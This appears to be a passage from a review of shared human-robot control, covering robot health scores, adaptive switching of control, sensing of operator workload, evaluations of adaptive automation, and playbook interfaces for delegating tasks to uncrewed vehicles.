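A better measure of performance might also help, since speed towards a goal can't distinguish a robot with spinning wheels from one with a noisy sensor. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, borrow an idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score of how ill a patient is. They use five "robot vitals" and convert each into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that its performance has degraded enough to make poor work or a breakdown likely.

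| Vital | What it can reveal | Probability of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the goal | The robot is stuck or going the wrong way | 0.06 if recent movement resembles steady progress (similarity of 0.3), 0.71 if it does not (−0.3) |
| Jolts | Rough ground that could tip the robot over | Close to 0 without jolts, rising as they get stronger |
| Growing gap between two estimates of position | The wheels are turning but the robot is not moving | Rises by 0.2 for each second that the gap keeps changing, reaching 1 after five seconds |
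| Speed | The robot has halted or is going too fast | 0.10 after one second at a standstill or above top speed, 0.90 after four |
| Noise in the laser scanner | The robot cannot sense its surroundings properly | 0.18 at a noise variance of 0.7, 0.88 at 1.4 |

Three of the vitals use an S-shaped curve, which stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. For speed, the formula is

P(suffering) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−1.5 · (t − 2.5)])

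where t is how many seconds the robot has been at a standstill or too fast. The researchers set the numbers from preliminary trials and earlier work, and another robot would need its own. A small robot, for example, tips over more easily than a sturdy one.

To combine the vitals, Ramesh and colleagues add up the five probabilities and scale the total, which in the simplest case means taking the average, P. Robot health over a period is then the sum, over all moments in that period, of

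P · log P

This is the negative of entropy, a term from information theory. It is zero when P is 0 and falls below zero as P rises, so a lower score means a less healthy robot.

However, P · log P is zero when P is 1 as well as when P is 0. If P is a plain average of the probabilities, health falls until P reaches about 0.37 and then rises. Suppose a robot has been at a standstill for four seconds, with probabilities of 0.90 for speed, 0.71 for progress, 0.18 for laser noise and about 0 for the other two. The average is 0.36 and health is −0.37, using natural logarithms. If the wheels have also been spinning for five seconds, the average rises to 0.56, but health improves to −0.32. P itself would be a safer trigger for handing over control.

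In tests, the health score nonetheless tracked induced faults well. Ramesh and colleagues had a simulated robot drive itself between two points, 15 times in each of ten conditions. They covered up to 40 percent of the floor with rough ground, added laser noise for seven seconds, or did both. Without faults, the drive took 40 seconds and health averaged −0.7. With both kinds of fault, health averaged between about −1.2 and −1.5. Across all runs, the rank correlation between health and completion time was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every slower run had lower health.

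In the second test, a real robot drove over a rubber mat that gripped its wheels and past obstacles, with noisy laser readings. The robot had no sensor for jolts, so the health score used the other four vitals. The correlation was −0.77. Health fell below −1.4 when the robot got stuck or failed, but health scores covered a similar range at the two harder difficulty levels.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because a robot that stops or makes no progress takes longer and also scores badly on two of the vitals. Most of the faults were also mild enough for the robot to finish, so the tests provide little evidence about the range in which the formula goes wrong. Neither test included an operator or a switch of control.

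Swinton, McGookin and Thomson (2024), in *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover*, adapted the method to a simulated Mars rover. Their four vitals were forward acceleration and the rates at which distance to the target, heading and motor voltage changed. Health dropped when they shifted the rover's heading measurement by 10 degrees and when they disabled one wheel motor. After the heading fault, it recovered once the rover's controls had compensated. On a winding path, delays caused by the faults also produced large drops in health, and the researchers concluded that the method needs to handle planned turns better. If a planned manoeuvre registers as a fault, the measure could start the same kind of conflict as the control switcher.

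### Showing operators the robot's health

A system can also show the score to the operator and leave the switching to them. In a pilot study reported in *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) added a coloured health bar, like those in video games, to the control screen. They rescaled health to run from 0 to 1 and coloured the bar green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5. Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while comparing rotated shapes on a second screen. The researchers told them to give the robot priority over the shapes.

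With the bar, participants controlled the robot manually for 65 percent of the time it was unhealthy, compared with 45 percent without the bar, a significant difference. The robot was unhealthy for 62 percent of the run with the bar and 78 percent without it, but this difference was not significant. Completion times were almost identical. Accuracy on the shapes fell significantly, from 95 to 90 percent, while NASA-TLX scores did not change. The bar apparently gave operators one more thing to watch, although the researchers had expected it to save attention.

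Most participants preferred having the bar. Three said its colour sometimes didn't match the robot's state, and one of them didn't know what to do when it was amber. The evidence is weak because the study had only eight participants, but it suggests that the bar affects when operators take over without reducing their workload.

### Switching before the trouble starts

The control switcher reacts only after the robot has slowed down. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to switch in advance. Their software divides the planned route into zones by whether each has laser noise, rough ground, both, or neither. For each zone, it looks up a robot's average health in similar conditions under manual control and under autonomy. When the robot enters the zone, the software selects whichever had the higher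 average.

Fourteen people used both this system and the original control switcher in simulation, again with rotated shapes as a second task. The experimenter counted a conflict whenever the operator overrode one of the software's switches within two seconds.

| Average per run | Original switcher | Predictive switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
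| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on the second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |
| Total time | 171 s | 178 s |
| NASA-TLX score | 50.0 | 46.7 |

The differences in conflicts, manual control and response time were significant. Those in total time, workload and the robot's health were not, although the system was meant to improve the robot's health. Nine of the 14 operators preferred the predictive system and one preferred the original. Operators worked more slowly on the second task with the predictive system, probably because they spent more time driving. For someone looking after several robots, this could matter more than the drop in conflicts.

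The predictive system also had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers had programmed in which hazard belonged to which zone. The experiment therefore shows what the software can do when given this information in advance, whereas a robot in a collapsed building would have to recognise the hazards through its own sensors. The participant who preferred the original switcher said that its mistakes were silly and easy to correct, and worried that the predictive system would make "smarter mistakes" that were harder to notice.

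### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask for help instead of handing over control unannounced. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, each robot works by itself where it can and drops to a lower level of autonomy when it needs a person. For example, a robot that needs advice on where to take a measurement suspends its mission and waits for the operator. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), however, reports that first responders who evaluated a robot for searching drug laboratories liked being able to take control but felt more comfortable with teleoperation as the default and autonomy as an addition.

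The robot also needs a rule for when to ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that use a language model to plan. The model scores the possible actions, and a statistical procedure called conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

The procedure sets its cut-off from past examples with known answers. Suppose there are 99 examples, and the designer accepts that the right action will be missing from the list at most 10 percent of the time. Each example's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means a bad guess. The cut-off is the 90th score in ascending order. If this is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. Told to fetch "the cup" from a table with two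 cups, the robot might give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Both pass, so it asks which one. If one cup had a probability of 0.9, the robot would fetch it without asking.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same procedure to a model that checks a robot's proposed actions, and adds learning to the options of acting and asking.

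A rule based only on the robot's uncertainty doesn't account for whether the operator is free to answer. With several robots, requests can queue, and a robot that waits for an answer may do worse than one that makes a reasonable guess. Researchers who study transfer of control therefore also consider delays and the burden of coordination, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Software can also learn such rules. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites a hierarchical learning system that reassigns tasks and sets levels of autonomy in teams of several people and robots. The system did better than fixed levels of autonomy when conditions changed during the mission.

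Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include the chance that the operator will actually step in. In their model, an attempt by the operator to take over without a request from the machine is worthwhile if

saving from human control ≥ h ÷ p

Here h is the cost to the operator of switching attention and p is the probability that they go through with the takeover. With h = 0.3, the saving must be at least 0.43 if p is 0.7, and at least 1.0 if p is 0.3. The machine's switching cost, a, sets a lower limit on p of h ÷ (h + a). With a = 0.2, the limit is 0.6. If p is below the limit, the system should not rely on the operator to step in and may need to alert them.

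Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a target altitude, where a lower total cost meant better performance. Their rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for permanent human control and 45.6 for permanent autonomy. A rule that called in the human whenever the error passed a threshold did worst, at 55.3. They attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the threshold rule switched only 0.9 times per run and theirs switched 1.8 times, so poor timing seems a likelier cause. The "human" was a second control program, and their rule had the correct value of p at every moment, which no real system would have.

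## Can a system spot overload and relieve it?

A robot can measure its own progress, but it can't directly measure how busy its operator is. The control switcher that Chiou and colleagues built could hand back a struggling robot while the operator was busy with another task. A system that recognised overload could avoid this and take on work instead. Researchers have tried to build such systems using brain signals, heartbeats, eye movements, mistakes and head position. The usefulness of these systems depends on how well the signals track workload, and on whether help timed by the signals works better than the same help given at other times.

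### Signals of workload

Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX are poor triggers because operators can't keep filling them in while they work. Zhang, Li and Wang (2020), in *Instantaneous mental workload assessment using time–frequency analysis and semi-supervised learning*, add that performance data are hard to get in some jobs, such as running a nuclear power plant. Sensors can record other signals continuously, but each has its own delays and errors:

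| Signal | What it can reveal | Rough delay | Calibration for each person | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves | Mental effort | Seconds, or up to half a minute with smoothing | Recordings of easy and hard work | Movement and speech |
| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal | About a second | Normal pupil size | Changes in light |
| Gaze and head direction | Where the person is looking | Under a second | Short procedure for eye trackers, little for head direction | Looking without paying attention |
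| Heartbeat | Effort and stress | Tens of seconds to minutes | Resting values | Physical exertion |
| Task performance | Whether the work is suffering | Until enough events have occurred | Standard for acceptable work | Luck, or extra effort that hides the strain |
| Hesitation and other visible behaviour | Uncertainty, searching, switching between tasks | Seconds to minutes | Usually little | Deliberate pauses |

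Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head usually grow stronger, and faster alpha waves further back grow weaker. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used this pattern in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* to estimate the workload of student air traffic controllers. Their software analysed two seconds of signal at a time, eight times a second, and discarded any stretch with a sudden jump, which usually comes from movement. Controllers talk and move as part of their job, probably more when they are busy, so an EEG system may lose data during the periods of high workload it is meant to detect.

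Eye trackers can measure gaze direction, which shows what someone is looking at, and pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Manzardo and colleagues used both to adjust an assembly robot's speed and path to the worker's attention and workload. Pupils also respond strongly to light, which makes workload harder to measure when an operator is watching a bright video feed from a moving robot.

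The heart tends to beat faster and at more regular intervals under strain. Each beat provides only one interval, so software needs many beats to measure this regularity. Climbing stairs or having an argument also raises the heart rate. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, reacts within a few seconds, but it also responds to arousal of any kind.

Performance is the most direct measure, because it shows whether the work is getting worse. But people can maintain their performance for a while by trying harder, so it may not drop until the operator is already in trouble. Performance also takes time to measure reliably. Suppose a system checks whether an operator notices at least two of four changes on a map. Someone who normally notices 60 percent of such changes would still fail this check about 18 percent of the time by chance.

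With cameras, operators don't have to wear sensors. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, filmed ten people assembling a gearbox while a robot arm handed them some of the parts. Software used head direction and hand position to work out whether they were attending to the assembly, the instructions, the stored parts or the robot. It calculated a score from five indicators, including how often they switched between these areas and how long their hands stayed almost still while they worked with the robot. The participants' workload ratings rose as the task got harder, and the score was significantly related to heart measurements in seven of the nine people with complete data.

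This is a recent example of what a camera can do, but the accuracy of the score is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues give only a p-value for each participant, so a significant relationship could be weak or even in the wrong direction. One of the p-values is negative, which is impossible. They describe the score as a behavioural proxy for workload, not a direct measurement.

### Why an accurate classifier can trigger at the wrong time

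A classifier is software that sorts signals into categories, such as high and low workload. To train theirs, Aricò and colleagues recorded each student's EEG during three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software identified which features of that student's EEG best separated the two, and the researchers tested it on parts of the recordings they had held back. On average it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

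These conditions were favourable because the classifier was trained and tested on the same person, on the same day and on the same simulator. Overlapping recordings can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. If each two-second stretch starts an eighth of a second after the previous one started, neighbouring stretches are almost identical, and a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training data.

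Performance can be much worse on a new day. In a competition that Roy and colleagues organised in 2021, eleven teams tried to recognise three levels of task difficulty from the EEG of 15 people, who had done the same tasks in three sessions a week apart. The teams could train on the first two sessions but had to classify the third. Even the best team's accuracy was below 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

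Classifying new people is also difficult, because physiological responses to the same task vary widely between individuals. For example, the heart data of the two participants mentioned earlier showed no significant relationship to the camera score. A new task may be harder still. Hard traffic differs from easy traffic in many ways besides mental effort, for example because there is more to look at and more to say over the radio. A classifier that has learned to recognise these other differences may fail on a task where overload comes from a single difficult decision.

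Retraining on real work is difficult because nobody knows exactly when the operator was overloaded. Zhang, Li and Wang note that people at work choose what to do next, so researchers can't label the recordings by difficulty as they would in an experiment. They train their classifier on a few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones, assuming that similar signals usually mean similar workload. This improved accuracy in their tests, but the assumption becomes less reliable if the operator's signals drift.

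Even a classifier that keeps its accuracy can give mostly false alarms when overload is rare. Suppose an operator works for 200 minutes, and software checks their workload every 30 seconds. Of the 400 checks, 20 fall in periods of overload and 380 do not. A classifier that is right 75 percent of the time in both cases would produce

- 0.75 × 20 = 15 correct alarms
- 0.25 × 380 = 95 false alarms

If an operator is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and a classifier correctly identifies 75 percent of both overloaded and normal moments, only 14 percent of its alarms would be correct. In a test with equal amounts of easy and hard work, 75 percent would be correct. Even if the classifier's accuracy rose to 95 percent, it would be wrong half the time it stepped in during actual work.

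One remedy is to act only when the classifier's confidence is very high, as Afergan and colleagues (2014) proposed for people planning the routes of uncrewed aircraft. In the example, a stricter rule might catch only half of the overloaded periods but flag just 2 percent of the others, for 10 correct alarms and about 8 false ones. The operator would get no help in the other 10 overloaded periods. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of help. Hiding a few irrelevant symbols after a false alarm does little harm, but taking the controls of a robot could start the kind of conflict that the control switcher did.

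A system can also adjust the robot without first labelling the operator's state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility study of personalized speed adaptation method based on mental state*, argue that a fixed rule such as "slow the robot down when the operator is tired" suits some people and not others, and may stop suiting someone as their skill improves. Their software learned a separate rule for each of six operators. It received signals from the brain and eyes, tried different robot speeds, and favoured those that led to better work. They report better operation with the personalised speeds. However, the software received feedback on its choices only after the operator had completed a task of several steps, so each new operator would have to work with the robot for some time while the software was still trying out speeds.

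### How the loop works

An adaptive system that relieves overload works in a loop, because the help changes the workload that the sensors measure next:

1. Sensors measure a signal, such as brain activity or missed events.
2. Software smooths it, so that a single odd reading has little effect.
3. It compares the smoothed value with a threshold.
4. If the value is too high, the system changes the task. It might identify targets for the operator, hide minor alerts, slow the robots down or, as in the workload-adaptive steering systems, change how strongly it assists.
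5. It holds the change for a while, so that help doesn't flicker on and off.

Smoothing makes the signal steadier but delays the response. Aricò and colleagues averaged their workload score over 30 seconds and set a separate threshold for each student, at 0.48 on average. If the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when traffic gets heavy, the average passes 0.48 after 14 seconds, so a shorter burst triggers no help. After a long busy spell, the help stays on for 16 seconds once the traffic has eased. These delays are acceptable when workload rises over several minutes, but too long when two robots both need attention within the same ten seconds.

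Designers often use two thresholds to prevent flickering. For example, help might start when the average rises above 0.55 and stop only when it falls below 0.40. An average that wanders between 0.45 and 0.52 would repeatedly cross a single threshold of 0.48, but it would cross neither of these. Designers can also set a minimum time between changes, as in the control switcher.

A second reason to hold the change is that, once the help is working, a low workload reading may mean either that the busy period is over or that the help is keeping workload down. If the system withdraws help in the second case, workload rises and the help has to return. The system can't distinguish the two cases using the operator's signals alone, so it also needs information about the task, such as how many vehicles are waiting for a decision.

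Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, warn that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower performance. The operator must notice the change and work out which jobs are still theirs while presumably overloaded. Afergan and colleagues suggest changing only parts of the display that the operator has no reason to monitor. This limits the confusion but rules out much of the help that would save the most work.

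### Help for air traffic controllers

In the main experiment by Aricò and colleagues, twelve students near the end of a three-year course managed simulated air traffic in two 15-minute sessions. Each session began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. In one session, when workload was high, the software showed only critical alarms, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more noticeable. In the other session, the software measured workload in the same way but did not change the display. The order of the sessions varied.

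The help came on more often during the hard period than the easy one (p = 0.04), so the trigger responded to difficulty as intended. Students worked faster in the session with help (p = 0.045). Their EEG workload scores were also lower with help in the hard period (p = 0.04), but didn't differ in the easy period. NASA-TLX scores were lower with help, but not significantly (p = 0.068). The students gave these ratings for whole sessions, which may have hidden a benefit limited to the hard period.

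The evidence for a benefit is modest, because the study had only twelve participants and several results were close to the 0.05 limit. The EEG score is also a weak measure of success because the same score switched on the help. A display with fewer aircraft and alarms might change brain activity just because there is less to look at. And since the hard period always came last, a signal that rose with time on the job would also have triggered more help near the end. The faster work is more convincing, but the experiment compared help only with no help, so a display that stayed simple throughout might have done just as well. Di Flumeri and colleagues later used a similar loop to detect falling vigilance instead of overload.

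### Supervising several vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested automation triggered by the operator's performance. Participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had six seconds to identify each target the drone found, and they decided what the ground robot should do whenever it stopped. They also answered radio messages addressed to them and questions about the situation. Eight times in each mission, an icon on the map moved without warning, and they had to press a key if they noticed.

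In a preliminary experiment, 16 participants noticed 35 percent of these moves when they happened during work with the drone, and only 13 percent when they coincided with a flashing signal from the ground robot. The moves were therefore a sensitive test of whether someone was keeping track of the map, but a slow one, because collecting four results took half a mission.

The main experiment had 16 new participants, who each flew twelve missions. In a third of these they worked without help. In another third, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission, whatever the participant's performance. In the rest, it did so at the same point only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. Once on, the help stayed on until the end, so it could not flicker. The table gives results for the second half of the mission, except for the workload rating, which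 covers all of it:

| | No help | Help for everyone | Help after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Response time to radio messages | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help significantly improved awareness of the map and situation, and lowered workload. Performance-triggered help was significantly better than help for everyone on every measure except the questions. Neither kind of help affected how well participants managed the ground robot. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation has a benefit beyond that of automation in general.

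The design gives little support for this conclusion. When radio messages were harder to handle, every participant in the adaptive condition fell below the threshold and got help at the same moment as in the fixed condition. In the easier missions, three participants did well enough to go without help the first time, and one did the second time. In the other 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the software gave the same help at the same time as in the fixed condition. Better timing can't explain a difference between missions where the help was identical. Chance or an unnoticed difference between the conditions seems more likely.

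The researchers also found that adaptive help brought weaker performers up to the level of stronger ones. In the first set of easier missions, the 13 people who got help had noticed fewer moves beforehand than the three who got none, but did about as well afterwards. Some of this catching up would probably have happened anyway, because people who do badly on four events are partly unlucky and tend to do better on the next four.

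The benefit of the help itself is much clearer. It relieved participants of a demanding task, and they used the attention they saved to keep better track of the map and answer more messages.

*Adaptive Aiding of Human–Robot Teaming* (de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011) describes two later experiments that used similar missions to study help that sometimes made mistakes. The first varied the reliability of the software that identified targets, and found that the person and the software together did better than either did alone. The second compared no help, fixed help, and help that depended on how demanding the task was at the time. Participants reported lower workload with the adaptive help than in the other two conditions, and had more trust in the automation and more self-confidence.

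This trigger measured the task instead of the operator, so it needed no sensors or individual calibration. It can't detect when one person is struggling with a load that another would find easy. But it can act before workload rises, because a system that controls several vehicles can often predict which will soon need attention.

### Checking whether the operator is free

A system can also look for signs that the operator is available, which is simpler than measuring workload. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) added a webcam to the control switcher. Software estimated how far the operator's head was turned from the control screen and smoothed the result. If the operator was looking elsewhere, the robot stayed in autonomy or switched to it. Otherwise, the switcher worked much as before.

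Eight people used both versions to explore a simulated area while comparing rotated shapes on a second screen. The researchers told them to prioritize the shapes. At one point in each run, laser noise hampered the robot's autonomous driving during the shape task.

| Average per run | Original switcher | With head direction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to explore the area | 242 s | 243.5 s |
| Correct answers on the shapes | 7.6 | 8.5 |
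| NASA-TLX score | 34.9 | 30.4 |
| All switches of control | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Switches by the system | 2.0 | 1.75 |

None of the differences was significant, but eight people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. With the original switcher, the noisy robot returned control to people who were busy with the shapes, which frustrated some of them. This didn't happen with the head-direction version, which was meant to prevent it.

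The webcam solved this problem because the second task was on a different screen. But an operator who supervises four robots from one screen may be looking at it while thinking about the wrong robot. Keeping a robot in autonomy because its operator is busy also doesn't improve its autonomous driving, so a robot stopped by laser noise may stay where it is.

### Is it the timing or the help?

Most of these experiments show that help is useful, which is no surprise when it removes part of the work. To justify sensors and classifiers, help must also work better because it comes at the right time. What an experiment can reveal about this depends on its comparison condition:

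| Comparison with adaptive help | What a benefit would show |
|---|---|
| No help | The help and its timing are useful together |
| Help throughout | Withdrawing help has advantages, although the amount of help also differs |
| The same amount of help at random times | The timing matters |
| Another person's schedule of help | Responding to this person's own state matters |

In the last design, a yoked control, the experimenter pairs participants. One gets help based on their own signals, and the other gets it at the same times, regardless of their own state. Both therefore get the same amount of help and the same number of changes. Suppose people make 20 errors without help, 14 with help on a partner's schedule and 12 with help on their own. Help on a partner's schedule prevents six errors, and timing it to the person's own signals prevents two more.

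Yoking has a weakness when both people face the same scripted mission. If traffic gets heavy for everyone in minute ten, the schedule copied to the partner also provides help at the right time. The comparison then measures the value of sensing the individual, but can miss the value of helping at busy moments. Random timing avoids this, but it may disrupt the work more than a sensible fixed schedule would, and so make the adaptive system look better.

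Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) ran a 40-minute test of sustained attention in *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*. Participants watched for a green letter K among two, five or nine other symbols, and the system changed the number of symbols according to their EEG. For some participants, it added symbols when engagement fell and removed them when engagement rose. For others, it did the reverse. Each participant was paired with a yoked control, who saw the same changes regardless of the control's own EEG.

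Only the people with the reversed rule got worse over time. Their partners saw the same changes and did not get worse, so the harm came from how the changes were timed to the participant's own state. People with the sensible rule did not get worse, but neither did their partners, so the experiment is better evidence that bad timing does harm than that good timing helps.

The best-known comparison for operators of uncrewed aircraft is Wilson and Russell's *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007). They trained a neural network on each participant's physiological signals to recognise high workload during simulated missions. The system gave help either when the network detected high workload or, in a comparison condition, at random times. Participants performed better when help was tied to their workload, which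 is stronger evidence that timing matters than a comparison with no help would be. The result doesn't show whether a simple rule, such as helping whenever several aircraft need attention, would have worked as well as the network.

Teo and colleagues, in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017), compared two kinds of help from a robot teammate: help based on a model of the participant's own physiological responses, and help that the system simply imposed. Performance improved more with help based on the individual model. This supports fitting the trigger to the person, which the large differences between people's responses also suggest.

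The evidence for well-timed help is promising but more limited than the evidence for help in general. A more demanding test would give one group of operators help triggered by physiological signals and another group the same amount of help triggered by the state of the task. If both groups did equally well, the task-based trigger would be preferable because it needs no electrodes or calibration.

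### Robots that adapt to workers

Factories are another setting for these methods. *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers’ Psychological States* (Morandini, Currò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies of robots that work alongside people, selected from 1,089 database records. Each study had to test real-time adaptation to a worker's psychological state during a recognisable work task. Some involved remotely operated robots or teams of several robots.

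Most of the robots adapted to workload, attention or situation awareness. Fewer responded to emotions, and some used signs of the worker's next movement. Common signals included variation in the heartbeat, skin conductance and gaze. The robots' responses included changing speed and taking over part of the task. Morandini and colleagues report that people and robots worked together more smoothly, and that mental workload and task performance improved.

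The review shows that the closed loop is practical with many kinds of sensors and robots, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit usually is, because it is a scoping review, which maps a field instead of combining effect sizes. It also included only published work, and experiments in which adaptation failed may be less likely to be published. The reviewers assessed the quality of each study, including whether it had a control group. However, comparing an adaptive robot with an unchanging one can't show whether the benefit comes from well-timed changes or from the robot simply being slower or doing more of the work.

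## How does a playbook for robots work?

In American football, a quarterback only has to name the play, and the other players adapt their parts of it to what the opposing team does. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly took four or five people to control. The US research programme that partly funded the work aimed to have one person control at least five aircraft.

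Their design has four parts:

1. A task hierarchy lists the plays and breaks each one into smaller tasks. The operator and the planning software both use it.
2. A planner fills in whatever the operator leaves open.
3. A feasibility check, which the planner also performs, tests whether the vehicles can do what the operator has asked.
4. An execution layer adjusts the plan from moment to moment and passes it to the vehicles' control software.

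### From a play to a plan

Miller and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with a ground attack. In this play, the aircraft always fly to the target, attack it and fly back. They may also assemble after take-off. The play may include suppressing the enemy's air defences with artillery, a decoy or an additional attack, or it may leave them alone. These two choices by themselves allow 2 × 4 = 8 versions of the mission. Calling the play authorises the automation to use any of the eight. If the operator insists on a decoy, two versions remain, one with assembly after take-off and one without.

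The operator decides how far down the hierarchy to go. In the prototype, an operator planning a mission against an airfield had to choose the play and mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. Those five selections could be enough for a workable plan, so the operator could then press a "Finish Plan" button or go on to choose the formation, the altitude or particular aircraft. Specifying everything in advance would be pointless, because some details, such as the right wing-flap setting, aren't known until a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs them.

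To complete a plan, the planner replaces each unfinished task with a known way of doing it, until it reaches tasks that the execution layer can handle. It also keeps track of limits such as fuel and deadlines. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 200 kilometres and the target is 80 kilometres from base. The return trip takes 160 kilometres, and the operator's staging point adds 30. Attacking the air defences as well would add another 20, for a total of 210, so the planner can grey out that option and still offer the decoy. If the operator's own instructions exceed the limit, the planner has to report the problem rather than silently drop an instruction.

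A plan can pass the check and still fail because of something the planner didn't know about, such as a headwind. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller therefore wants the planner to keep checking during the mission and to report when the plan is no longer likely to succeed. The prototype was for planning before take-off. Planning is harder when plays are called in flight because, for example, the planner has to recognise that an aircraft already in the air can skip the take-off.

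### Five ways to delegate

Miller identifies five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can give, each with a different duty for the automation. The examples here are for drones watching a warehouse:

| Instruction | Example | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get me live video of the warehouse" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | "Fly to the warehouse, circle it twice and come back" | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
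| Negative constraint | "Don't fly over the school" | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
| Positive constraint | "Pass over the north gate on the way" | Include this, or report that it can't |
| Priority | "A clear picture matters more than saving fuel" | Choose the options that score best by this standard |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something unexpected happens. If smoke hides the warehouse, a drone given the plan circles twice and returns without useful video, even though it has done what the operator asked. A drone given the goal has to try something else, such as a thermal camera. An operator who gives a goal therefore has less to specify, but the drone's behaviour is harder to predict.

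Miller's prototypes supported only plans and positive constraints. Supporting goals would have required changing the task hierarchy, which listed actions but not their intended results. Supporting negative constraints would have taken less work, possibly just an addition to the interface.

A separate system used priorities to share out bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise this to 0.8 if one reconnaissance task needed the information from a particular satellite. The software used the first rule that matched a request, so specific rules had to come before general ones. It could also combine the priorities of several commanders. In one example, a commander rates a request at 0.9, the next commander up overrides this with 0.5, and the software averages that with the top commander's 0.7 to get 0.6.

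### One call in IMPACT

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator defends a simulated military base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, use air surveillance of a building as an example of a play. In a later version of the station, the call goes roughly like this:

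1. The operator right-clicks the building on a map and picks air surveillance from a menu of plays that suit the location. They can also call the play by voice or touch.
2. A software agent proposes a vehicle, based on travel time, fuel use and other factors.
3. A route planner finds the quickest way there that avoids no-fly zones, and the route appears on the map as a dashed line.
4. The operator changes the proposal or confirms it. The play starts, and the line becomes solid.
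5. A monitor follows the play and alerts the operator if the vehicle is going to be late.

Suppose the operator needs video within 180 seconds and the drones fly at 25 metres per second. Drone A is 3 kilometres from the building, but a no-fly zone lengthens its route to 5 kilometres, which takes 200 seconds. Drone B is 4 kilometres away with a clear route, which takes 160 seconds, so the agent proposes B. After 40 seconds, B has covered 1 kilometre when a headwind slows it to 20 metres per second. The remaining 3 kilometres will now take 150 seconds, so B will arrive after 190 seconds. The monitor alerts the operator that B will be 10 seconds late. The operator can accept the delay or look for another vehicle.

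The operator has to specify only the play and the place. They can also choose the vehicle, the sensor or the pattern the drone flies over the building, and can enter information the software may lack, such as poor visibility. If no play fits, they can build one from scratch with little help from the automation, or direct a vehicle by keyboard and mouse. Both take longer than using a ready-made play. One solution is to supply more plays, and IMPACT grew from 13 plays for six vehicles to 25 plays for twelve. But a longer list takes more time to learn, especially for an operator who calls plays by voice and has to remember their names.

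An operator who runs several plays at once also has to remember why each one is running. IMPACT's task manager lists the operator's tasks by priority and shows which steps are complete. In a redesign, Frost and colleagues gave each task the same colour as its plays, because users had asked for a clearer connection between the two.

### Letting the system call plays

A playbook becomes adaptive when the system takes over some of the play-calling from the operator. It might suggest a play, fill in more details of one the operator has called, or start one by itself when the operator's workload rises.

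IMPACT's task manager can already suggest plays. When a chat message about an unidentified boat arrives, for example, the task manager shows a checklist of responses agreed in advance, with a button that opens the right play. The operator still has to press the button and confirm the play.

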